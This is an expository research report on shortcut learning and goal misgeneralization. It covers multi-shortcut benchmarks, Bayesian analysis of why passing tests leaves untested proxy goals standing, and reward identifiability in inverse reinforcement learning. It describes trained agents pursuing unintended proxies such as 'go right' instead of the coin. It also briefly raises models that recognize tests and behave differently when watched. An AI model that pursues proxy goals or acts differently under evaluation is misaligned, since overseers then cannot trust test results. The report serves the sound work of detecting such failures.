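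Strictly speaking, the shortcuts in these pictures are misleading, although Li and colleagues describe them as absent, because an urban car with an unusual background stands on a country road. When the background and object are both unusual, accuracy is only 28.4 per cent. A network that merely lacked information would get about 50 per cent by guessing, so the background and object together must influence this network's answers more than the car does.

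A weighted vote can produce this pattern. Suppose the car has a weight of 1 and the two shortcuts have a weight of 0.8 each. Each cue adds its weight to the total for the right class if it suggests that class, and subtracts it otherwise. If only the background misleads, the total is $1-0.8+0.8=1$, and the answer is right. If both shortcuts mislead, the total is $1-0.8-0.8=-0.6$, and the answer is wrong. Tests that make one shortcut misleading at a time would find no errors, even though the network gets every picture with two misleading shortcuts wrong. A network can therefore fail in this way even when it gives the intended feature, here the car, more weight than any single shortcut.

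### What happens when one shortcut is suppressed

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. Several training methods use labels for the background or object in each picture, generally to reweight or resample the pictures. When the methods had labels for only one shortcut, accuracy became more sensitive to the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole.

Resampling illustrates the reason. Suppose the algorithm discards pictures until urban and country backgrounds are equally common for both kinds of car. The background then carries no information about the class, but the object beside the car still predicts it correctly 95 per cent of the time, so the network still has a reason to use that shortcut. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why the network doesn't fall back on the intended feature. Once a shortcut fits most of the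 training examples, the error on them is already small, so little pressure remains to learn anything else.

The next table gives the accuracy loss, in points, that Li and colleagues measured when the unlabelled cue misled and the labelled cue did not. The "average effect" columns are this report's own calculations from their figures. They give the loss from a misleading unlabelled cue, averaged equally over two situations, one where the labelled cue agrees with the car and one where it disagrees.

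| Method | Background labelled: loss from object | Average effect of object | Object labelled: loss from background | Average effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.3 | 33 | 15.4 | 37 |
| gDRO | 26.9 | 40 | 31.4 | 44 |
| DI | 27.0 | 28 | 36.1 | 38 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 38 | 60.2 | 64 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 32 | 19.1 | 39 |

By the published measure, every method increased dependence on the unlabelled cue, in one case almost fourfold. The average, however, rose clearly only for SUBG with object labels, from 37 to 64 points. Most of the other averages moved by only a few points, and two fell slightly.

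The two measures differ because the cues are redundant. In the ordinary network, a helpful background usually keeps the answer correct when the object misleads. Once a method makes the network ignore the background, that help is gone, so a misleading object causes a larger loss even if the network gives the object exactly the same weight as before. With background labels, DI loses 27.0 points when only the object misleads and 25.2 when both cues do, so the background has practically stopped mattering. The ordinary network loses 11.3 and 68.5 points in the same two situations. Much of what looks like a strengthened shortcut is therefore an existing shortcut that the other one had been masking. The harm is real either way for somebody whose pictures mostly have the usual background, but a bigger loss after suppression doesn't prove that the network switched from one cue to the other.

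When the methods had labels for both shortcuts, they depended less on both but became less accurate on ordinary pictures. DI reduced every loss to about two points or less, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 89.0 per cent. SUBG's fell to 71.1 per cent, which would be explained if it balances the data by cutting every combination of car, background and object down to the size of the rarest one, since that keeps only about 1 per cent of the training pictures.

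Other methods try to work without labels by inferring the shortcuts from a briefly trained network. One of them, EIIL, suppresses whatever that network has learned, and which shortcut then caused the larger loss depended on when the researchers stopped training the network. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6 per cent of the time and the object 60.6 per cent of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. With one pass, EIIL cut the loss from a misleading background to 4.2 points, but the loss from a misleading object rose to 24.7. With two passes, the loss was 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object.

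Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found a shortcut that nobody had listed as a candidate. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and networks had learned to use it. Overlaying a similar watermark on all the test pictures reduced the accuracy of one widely used network from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. But the ImageNet results are weaker evidence that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. Training against texture cues raised the watermark's effect on the carton category from 30 to 36 points, but that category has only 50 test pictures, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Across all categories, the loss from the watermark grew by about half a point.

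### Multiple shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed the redundancy more clearly than the strengthening. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), models given ordinary training on UrbanCars lose 8.3 points when the background misleads, 10.1 when the object does, and 61.4 when both do, averaged over three seeds. The single losses are somewhat smaller than Li and colleagues found, but the loss when both cues mislead exceeds their sum by just as much.

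In the same comparison, suppression methods mostly helped little, and there was little sign that weakening one shortcut strengthened the other. EIIL, SPARE and CSI left the losses when only one cue was misleading about the same or slightly lower, and still lost between 45 and 59 points when both were. Sebra reduced the loss from the background to 3.8 points, while the loss from the object rose to 14.8, but with a spread of 8 points across three seeds, that increase could easily be chance. Whether suppressing one shortcut strengthens another therefore seems to depend on the method and its settings.

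Two methods in the comparison dealt with both shortcuts. ShortcutProbe brought all three losses down to about 3 points. Peel, the paper's own method, lost at most about 2 points and kept an accuracy of 97.3 per cent on ordinary pictures. The paper labels this version of Peel "hand list", which suggests a person supplied the cues to look for. The Last Layer Ensemble of Li and colleagues likewise needs to know the number and type of shortcuts, because it trains a separate final layer for each type of altered picture. It lost 5.9 points when both cues misled. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still cites it as an approach to several coexisting shortcuts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* objects that such knowledge is impractical to obtain for realistic problems, which may have many misleading correlations.

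*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tests CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches pictures with text descriptions, and finds that one version's accuracy on UrbanCars falls from 79.6 to 36.4 per cent when the background is unusual. It breaks down the results by background and object separately, so it would miss a loss that appears only when both mislead. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) includes that case. For plain CLIP and two methods of correcting it without retraining, accuracy in the worst group with both cues unusual is between 0 and 1.61 per cent. It is hard to tell whether this is an extreme form of the same failure, because overall accuracy is only 50 to 53 per cent in a task with two answers, and a model that gave the same answer to nearly every picture would also score close to zero in its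 worst group.

Evidence from language models is similarly mixed. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of social bias sometimes reduced others and sometimes made them worse. It cautions that small numbers of test items for religion and gender may have exaggerated these changes. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how coexisting shortcuts affect one another as a question for future research.

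### When any rule is possible

A weighted vote is neither an "all" rule nor an "any" rule, so a list with only those two forms would have missed it. The most cautious experimenter would admit every possible rule. With $n$ cues that are each present or absent, there are $2^n$ patterns, and a rule can assign "go" or "don't go" to each pattern independently. Training fixes the response to two of them, the pattern with every cue and the pattern with none. That leaves

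$$2^{\,2^n-2}$$

rules that fit everything in training. For three cues there are 64.

Testing one new pattern eliminates exactly half of the remaining rules. These rules form pairs that differ only on that pattern, and the agent's response eliminates one rule from each pair. With three cues, 32 rules survive the first test, 16 the second, and only one the sixth. Goldman and Kearns prove a more general result for any set of rules $C$ that contains, for every two of its rules, the rule that outputs "yes" exactly where those two disagree. Each well-chosen example then eliminates at least half of the remaining alternatives, so about $\log_2|C|$ examples are enough.

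One test eliminates half of the rules that fit the training, but there are so many rules that this hardly helps. Ten cues make 1,024 patterns, of which 1,022 are untested, so about $4.5\times10^{307}$ rules fit the training. After one test, 1,021 patterns are still untested, and for each of them, exactly half of the remaining rules send the agent to the object, just as before. For example, seeing the agent approach a yellow, round object in the middle of a level gives no information about what it will do with a yellow, square one. After a hundred tests, fewer than one rule in $10^{30}$ remains, but the agent's response to the other 922 patterns is still undetermined.

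Most of these rules are absurd. One sends the agent to yellow objects, but not to round ones unless they are near a wall. The great majority are ruled out by the mild restriction that adding a cue to an object never stops the agent from approaching it. This cuts the number of rules that fit the training from 16,384 to 166 with four cues, and from 64 to 18 with three. One of those 18 is a majority vote, in which any two cues outweigh the third.

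Under this restriction, testing one pattern can also show how the agent would respond to others. Suppose the three cues are yellow, round and next to the end wall, and the agent ignores an object that is yellow and round but far from the wall. It must then also ignore objects far from the wall that are only yellow or only round, so 5 of the 18 rules remain. If it goes to the object instead, 13 remain. The restriction is plausible for many agents but not all. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents seemed to avoid lines of an unfamiliar colour, so adding a cue could have driven them away.

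To predict anything about an untested pattern, an experimenter therefore has to rule out some candidates without testing them, or at least consider them less likely. The same is true of learning algorithms, as the title of Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) suggests. Li and colleagues similarly cite a proof that no method can remove shortcuts without some built-in assumption about what the shortcuts are like.

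## Why passing a test leaves untested proxies standing

An experimenter who thinks some candidates more likely than others can give each a probability and revise it by Bayes' rule after every test. The odds between two candidates change only if they predicted different behaviour, so that the observed behaviour was more probable under one than under the other.

### What a clean pass changes

Suppose an experimenter moves the coin in CoinRun and considers three goals the agent might have learned. The experimenter assigns a probability of 0.4 to "get the coin", the intended goal, 0.4 to "go right", and 0.2 to "go to anything yellow". Nothing else in the level is yellow, so the test doesn't distinguish the yellow proxy from the intended goal. The agent fetches the coin, which a "go right" agent would never do in this idealized example.

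| Candidate | Before the test | Likelihood of a pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Go right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to anything yellow | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |

Passing the test rules out "go right", which had a probability of 0.4, and raises the probabilities of the intended goal and the untested proxy by the same factor of 5/3. The odds between them therefore stay at 2 to 1. Repeating the test a thousand times would give the same numbers. The probability of the intended goal can't rise above 0.67 until some test separates the coin from the colour yellow.

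The test still helped, because it lowered the probability that the agent follows some proxy from 0.6 to 0.33. But an experimenter who had thought only of "get the coin" and "go right" would have become certain that the agent had the intended goal after watching the same run.

### Ten coins in ten levels

Real agents sometimes miss a coin that they are after and sometimes hit one that they are not. Suppose a coin-seeker gets the coin on 95 per cent of levels and an indifferent agent on 50 per cent, which is close to the 55.5 per cent that Armstrong and colleagues measured for a policy that could not see the screen. Each coin then multiplies the odds in favour of the seeker by $0.95/0.50=1.9$, and each miss multiplies them by $0.05/0.50=0.1$. If the levels are independent, $h$ coins and $m$ misses multiply the odds by

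$$1.9^{\,h}\times 0.1^{\,m}.$$

Collecting the coin in all ten levels favours the seeker over the indifferent agent by about 613 to 1. Nine coins favour the seeker by 32 to 1, and eight by only 1.7 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. Seven coins favour the indifferent agent by about 11 to 1.

With the starting probabilities from the table, getting the coin in all ten levels reduces the probability of "go right" to about 0.001. The other two candidates are again at 0.67 and 0.33. An agent that seeks yellow things also gets the coin 95 per cent of the time, so the levels don't change the odds between these two.

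The figure of 613 also depends on how indifferent the rival agent is to coins. An agent that moves right but makes short detours for nearby coins might collect 85 per cent of the coins. Collecting ten coins in ten levels would then favour the pure coin-seeker by only about 3 to 1.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a method for deciding whether a system is an agent, and Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization takes its comparison between agents and devices from that method. The method builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. The mechanical description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of weights,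 whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

A device reacts directly to what it observes, whereas an agent picks moves that serve a goal. The observer initially assigns a probability of one half to each kind of explanation.

To find the likelihood of a path under a goal $R$, the method supposes that the agent takes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move otherwise. It then averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, so the observer need not know how error-prone the agent is. If there are four possible moves and exactly one of them is best at every step, a path of $T$ steps with $k$ best moves has the likelihood

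$$p(\tau\mid R)=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac13\right)^{T-k}.$$

If all ten steps of a path are best for one goal and only five are best for another, the first goal is $252\times243\approx 61{,}000$ times as likely to produce the path. But if all ten steps are also best for a third goal, such as a square further along the same corridor, the first and third goals tie exactly. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, several goals stay tied like this while the system walks down a corridor that leads to all of them.

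Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid. Their list of goals contained "reach this square" for every accessible square, plus "reach the marked goal, wherever it is", and they gave every goal equal prior probability. A script generated four types of path, each from a random starting square. A smaller number in the middle columns means the explanation predicts the path better.

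| Type of path | What the script does | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Walks straight to the marked goal, which is in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Walks straight to the usual square, although the marked goal is elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moves at random for 50 steps, unless it comes across one memorized route to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
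| Robust | Walks straight to the marked goal, which is in a random square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column identifies the capability failure, but it is the same for the misgeneralizing path and the robust one. Only the posterior probabilities of the individual goals can distinguish those two paths.

On an in-distribution path, an agent would make the same move at every step whether it was trying to "reach the usual square" or "reach the marked goal", so the two end up equally probable. Moving the marked goal distinguishes between them, but an agent that walks to the marked goal in its new square could equally have wanted to reach that particular square all along. The experimenter has to move the goal again to rule this out.

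### When the right goal is not on the list

A goal missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and no path can raise it. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to one, so the result doesn't show that the right goal is missing. The grid test could not have exposed this weakness because its script was built around squares and marked goals that were also on the list.

Two of Orseau and colleagues' examples do expose it. In one, a system heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. At first, the list contained only agents that keep a single goal, and $-\ln p$ was 92.1 for the agent explanation and 64.5 for the device, which overwhelmingly favoured the device. When the list also allowed agents that switch goals, the agent explanation's value for the same path fell to 30.3, which favoured the agent explanation just as overwhelmingly.

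In the other example, a system moves at random for 100 steps, and the method gives a probability of 0.92 that it is a device. The device explanation scores 141.6 and the agent explanation scores 144.1, where lower is better. A rule that gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score $100\ln 4\approx138.6$, which is better than both. The 0.92 therefore means only that the device is the better of two poor explanations.

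Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that includes every computable reward function and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Nobody can compute this version exactly. It also can't distinguish between two goals that recommend the same moves, so the odds between them remain those set by their program lengths.

### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about how much an experiment can establish when the right theory may not be among those considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem's discussion of light. An experiment that refuted the theory that light consists of projectiles would prove that light is a wave only if it could not be anything else, and Duhem saw no way to be sure of that.

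The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that present theories probably have unconceived alternatives, which are theories that nobody has thought of yet but that the current evidence also supports. When physicists accepted Aristotle's mechanics, and later Descartes's and Newton's, their evidence also supported the then-unconceived theories that later replaced them. An alternative only has to fit the evidence so far, and its predictions may later differ from the accepted theory's. An untested proxy survives a decorrelating test in the same way.

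The maze experiments also show, on a small scale, that a list of candidate goals can look complete to competent people and still lack the best one. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a choice between colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later attributed much of its behaviour to a third candidate, a single colour channel, though one of their control experiments fits that candidate poorly too. Mini and colleagues expected their mouse to pursue the cheese or the corner, and at first dismissed the runs where it went somewhere else. There are too few cases to estimate how often this happens, and researchers write them up because they found something unexpected.

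Stanford's argument has critics. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that it provides no evidence that theories accepted now are likely to have plausible rivals of this kind. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, asks when a failure to find a rival is good evidence that there is none. Let $a$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that no rival exists, and let $d$ be the probability that a search would find a rival if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that no rival exists becomes

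$$\frac{1}{1+(1-d)\left(\frac1a-1\right)}.$$

With $a=0.5$, an unsuccessful search raises the probability to 0.91 if it had a 90% chance of finding an existing rival, but only to 0.56 if it had a 20% chance. Dellsén argues that the thoroughness of a search depends on facts such as how long scientists have accepted a theory and how their community is organized. The same reasoning applies to trained agents. Several groups have spent years proposing explanations for the CoinRun agent's behaviour, so a new explanation would be more surprising there than for a network that one person trained last week and tested once.

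Some Bayesians reserve a share of the probability for "something else". In the coin example, the experimenter could give it 0.1 and scale the other three candidates down to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.18. The difficulty is that "something else" makes no predictions. If $\lambda$ is the unknown probability that it would produce a pass, the probability of the intended goal after a clean pass is

$$\frac{0.36}{0.54+0.1\lambda},$$

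which lies anywhere between 0.56 and 0.67. If somebody later names a new proxy, the experimenter can take its probability out of this reserve and check it against the old runs. If an agent with the new proxy would also have fetched the coin, all the earlier passes count for nothing against it.

Adding candidate hypotheses during learning can lose a standard guarantee of Bayesian learning, that beliefs eventually merge with the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that one scheme for adding them loses this guarantee, and offers another that keeps a version of it. No such guarantee helps tell the proxy from the coin while every test keeps the two together.

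### Why a failure says more about the intended goal

An agent that pursues only the coin, and can recognize and reach it, will fetch it. So if the agent competently runs past the coin, and the experimenter has checked that it can recognize and reach it, the coin is not its only goal. Fetching the coin does not show that the coin is its only goal, because a pass rules out only the proxies that would have led the agent to do something else. Every other proxy remains possible, as does the intended goal.

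These tests count against a goal only as the agent's sole driver. Mini and colleagues' maze agent went to the cheese in 71 per cent of the runs where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, which counts equally against each as its only driver. A failure also does not identify the proxy. When the CoinRun agents failed, "go right" and "go to the end wall" both remained possible explanations.

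Duhem also warned about interpreting failures. A theory makes predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them to give up. In these experiments, the extra assumptions are the agent's competence and recognition. An experimenter can test these separately, for instance by checking whether the agent gets over obstacles, but in CoinRun recognition has proved harder to check than competence.

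With noisy agents, a failure is strong evidence but not a refutation. At the rates used above, one miss counts ten to one against the coin-seeker, and it takes four coins to outweigh it. But this imbalance depends on the rates. On harder levels, where a seeker gets the coin 70 per cent of the time and an indifferent agent 5 per cent, one coin counts 14 to 1 in favour and one miss only about 3 to 1 against. A pass can therefore be stronger evidence about "go right" than a failure, but it still doesn't change the odds between the coin and the colour yellow.

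### Are the surviving proxies too contrived to matter?

One objection is that some proxies always survive testing, and that most of them deserve to be ignored. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, yet scientists draw a smooth one and move on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan complains that arguments of this sort treat every logically possible explanation as equally reasonable. Philip Kitcher asks people who worry about unspecified rival explanations to produce one.

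Even Kyle Stanford sets aside rival theories that anyone could produce by a formula, such as "the world obeys this theory while someone is watching and a different one otherwise". The hypothesis that an agent wants the coin except on levels nobody has tested yet is a rival of this kind. If the intended goal has a prior probability of 0.5, "go right" has 0.49, and all such rivals together have 0.01, then passing a test that rules out "go right" raises the probability of the intended goal to about 0.98, and the experimenter can reasonably stop there.

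One of the coin experiments supports the objection. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin in the last fifth of each level, and the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. They did not learn the more complicated proxy of running right first and then looking for the coin.

The objection works only if the surviving proxies are more complicated than the intended goal. But Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be simpler, like "move right", or to give reward more often, like collecting keys. They compare this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it.

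A preference for simplicity then favours the proxy. Suppose a goal whose description takes $\ell$ bits gets a prior probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, as in the complete version of Orseau and colleagues' method. A proxy three bits shorter than the intended goal starts out eight times as probable. If a test does not separate the two, passing it leaves that ratio unchanged, so the intended goal has a probability of at most 1/9.

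Simplicity also depends on how a goal is described. A person finds "go to the yellow line" natural and "go to whatever shows up in the green channel" contrived, but the green channel may well be the simpler cue for a network that receives the colour channels separately. Philosophers have long disputed whether simplicity is a guide to truth at all. Much of the earlier discussion was abstract, but Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, examines how far simplicity and similar virtues can settle actual scientific cases.

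The objection therefore applies to arbitrary exceptions but not to simple cues that happened to be correlated with the coin. An experimenter who has tested direction but not colour has no grounds to call colour contrived. Even the rival hypothesis that the system behaves differently when watched is less far-fetched for a model that can recognize tests than for the laws of physics.

### Underspecification

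D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied underspecification in models that make predictions rather than choose actions. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which behaviour the user gets.

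Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data fix only this difference. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early figures equally well. But the peak depends on the product $\beta D$, and the share of people infected at the peak is

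$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

This is about 30 per cent in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second.

For larger models, the researchers trained many copies that differed only in something arbitrary, usually the seed. They checked that the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, then ran "stress tests" on changed data. For example, 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed were all about 75.9 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, with a spread of 0.11 points. The researchers looked for differences in the copies' stress-test results that were large, systematic and not predicted by ordinary performance. They report evidence of underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging and language processing.

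The clearest numbers come from a study that predicted the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so such models usually include one representative from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models with different representatives. The models did about equally well on new British data, but their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.20). Part of that weakness is unavoidable, because a ranking of nearly equal models is largely noise. The wider spread in the second group is more informative. The training data can't show which variant in a cluster matters, as with other cues that move together.

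This design detects underspecification only when the copies disagree. The CoinRun agents from ten seeds all ran past the coin, so comparing them would have shown little variation, even though training had left the goal open. Langosco and colleagues regard their CoinRun and maze tasks as underspecified. Apparently the training method favoured the same proxy every time. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator, because retraining a model several times does not explore every model the procedure could return.

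Later researchers extended the idea to agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed was enough to change an agent's preferences in their mazes, and they cite Sellam and colleagues (2021), who found a similar effect in language models. Friedl and colleagues (2026) proved a related impossibility theorem about goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one network's behaviour may no longer hold after somebody retrains it with another seed. A pass may not hold either, so an experimenter who retrains the agent has to test the new one as well.

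## Choosing a series of tests

An experimenter who sees each test's result before designing the next can choose the test that best separates the remaining candidate goals. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study a more general version of this problem, in which the candidates are all possible reward functions rather than a short list of goals. They usually watch an agent in one fixed environment and try to infer which reward it is maximizing. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so most methods use a rule of thumb to choose among them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) instead let the experimenter choose a series of environments, and they ask how many it takes to find the agent's reward.

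### Rewards that fit the observed behaviour

In this setting, an environment has $d$ states, such as the squares of a maze. For each action $a$, a table $P_a$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The agent receives a reward $R(s)$ whenever it arrives in state $s$, discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and follows an optimal policy $\pi$. The experimenter knows everything except $R$.

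A theorem of Ng and Russell says that $\pi$ is optimal exactly if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the table of movements under the policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. In words, there is no state where the agent would gain by taking action $a$ once and then going back to its policy. Each of these inequalities is linear in $R$, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides. Observing the agent in another environment adds more inequalities and cuts the region down, much as a decorrelating test shortens a list of candidates.

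Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Only $x$ may carry a reward, or another square $y$ on some of those paths may carry a smaller one. Moving the walls can show that $y$ is rewarding too. In another layout, the agent prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11. If the agent discounted rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step and stayed at the square it reached, the reward at $y$ would have to be at least about $0.8^{7}\approx0.21$ of the reward at $x$.

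### Two binary searches

Amin and Singh first suppose that the experimenter can build any environment on the given states, including ones where an action sends the agent straight from one state to any other. Their method begins by finding the most and least rewarding states. The experimenter pairs up the states and, within each pair, gives the agent one action that keeps it where it is and another that moves it to the partner state. If the agent stays in $s$, then $R(s)$ is at least the partner's reward. One environment holds $d/2$ pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates, and about $\log_2 d$ experiments find the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

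The experimenter then measures every other state on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The new environment makes these two inescapable. In each remaining state $s$, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha_s$. The gamble is worth $1-\alpha_s$, so the agent's choice shows whether $R(s)$ lies above or below that number. The experimenter adjusts every $\alpha_s$ and repeats, halving the uncertainty about all the states at once. To learn every reward within an error of $\varepsilon$, the whole method takes about

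$$2\log_2 d+\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

experiments, which is of order $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, that comes to 7 experiments for the best state, 7 for the worst and 6 for the gambles, or 20 in all.

Twenty experiments are enough only because each "experiment" reveals the agent's whole policy, which is what it would do in every state. Finding the best of 100 states takes 99 comparisons, finding the worst takes another 99, and six gambles in each of the other 98 states add 588, making 786 choices in total. An experimenter who had to start the agent in a state and watch would see only about one of these choices per run. A single run in a CoinRun level with a moved coin is closer to one such choice than to one of Amin and Singh's experiments.

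### A greedy method for restricted environments

Some environments can't be built, such as a maze where one step leads from a corner to the opposite corner with probability 0.3, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has to choose from a fixed set. For each environment in the set, their greedy method takes the region of rewards that still fit the agent's observed behavior and calculates how much of its volume the least informative possible result would remove. The experimenter observes the agent in the environment where this amount is largest, then repeats the process.

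The greedy method has a guarantee because experiments have diminishing returns. Anything an experiment would remove from the region late in the series, it would also have removed earlier. If the best possible strategy can guarantee to remove a certain volume with $n$ experiments, the greedy method removes at least 99 per cent of that volume with about $n\ln100\approx4.6n$ experiments.

Amin and Singh tried it with simulated agents on a 10 by 10 grid where the experimenter could only put up walls. One random square carried a reward of 10, five others carried 1, and the rest carried nothing. They measured the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the lowest error across 100 random mazes and several settings was above 5, more than half of the largest reward. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had an error of 0.27, while the better of two methods that chose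 mazes at random had an error of 0.97. The greedy method needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97. An estimate with an error of 0.97 could miss one of the small rewards almost completely.

The exact calculation is impractical, so in each round the program compared only 10 random mazes, using 1,000 rewards sampled from the region. At the end it chose one reward from those that fitted, favouring rewards that are zero on most squares. This suited the problem, where 94 squares were empty, but it could mislead an experimenter whose agent has small rewards for many things. These figures also come from the easier setting, where the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy.

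### What no series of tests can settle

Some reward functions remain indistinguishable however many environments the experimenter tries. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes only the units, and adding the same number to every state gives the agent a bonus that it can't influence. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour in every environment if and only if they are equal after each is rescaled so that its worst state gets 0 and its best gets 1. No environment can therefore distinguish $(1,2,3,4)$ from $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1)$. This ambiguity doesn't matter, because an agent that values the coin at 10 and the wall at 0 has the same goal as one that values them at 1 and 0.

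Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent keeps receiving it whatever the agent does. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, so a bonus for every time step would give the agent a reason to avoid the coin, unless the bonus continued after the episode ended.

A constant reward is also impossible to rule out, because every action is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Amin and Singh accept this and require their method to find the right reward only when it is not constant. Comparing probabilities handles this case better. If an indifferent agent picks one of four moves at random, it has less than a one in a million chance of making ten particular moves in a row, so a reward that predicted those moves soon becomes far more probable than a constant one.

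Further experiments can remove only the ambiguity between goals that recommend the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but different behaviour elsewhere, such as "get the coin" and "go right".

### Why two environments can be enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, typically need only two environments, because their agent gives away more. It sometimes takes inferior actions, with the probability

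$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as usual afterwards, $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choices are. If the agent goes right 73 per cent of the time and left 27 per cent, the values of the two actions differ by $\lambda\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx\lambda$. How often the agent takes each action therefore shows how strongly it prefers one to the other, while an optimal agent's choice shows only which one it prefers.

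One environment is still not enough. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ unknowns are left over. Cao and colleagues prove that for any guess $v(s)$ about the values of the states, exactly one reward function yields that guess and the observed policy:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

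where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The policy alone doesn't show whether an action is rewarding in itself or leads somewhere good. A CoinRun agent that runs right may like moving right, or it may expect something at the end of the level.

Changing where the actions lead separates the two. With a second environment, there are two unknown values for each state, and the policies give $nk$ equations. A maze with 100 squares and four actions gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, only a constant added to all rewards remains undetermined. The same agent with a different discount factor can also serve as the second case.

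The noise provides a unit, so the scale of the rewards is no longer ambiguous. This works only if the experimenter already knows $\lambda$, because doubling $\lambda$, the rewards and the values together leaves every probability unchanged. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the environments hardly differ, small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the reward. Those frequencies can be hard to estimate for a well-trained agent. If it takes some action once in a thousand visits to a state, estimating that rate to within about 10 per cent requires around 100,000 visits.

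### Assumptions that trained networks break

Both results assume that the experimenter knows which states the reward depends on, sees the agent's policy, and knows how the agent turns values into choices. All three assumptions can fail for a trained network.

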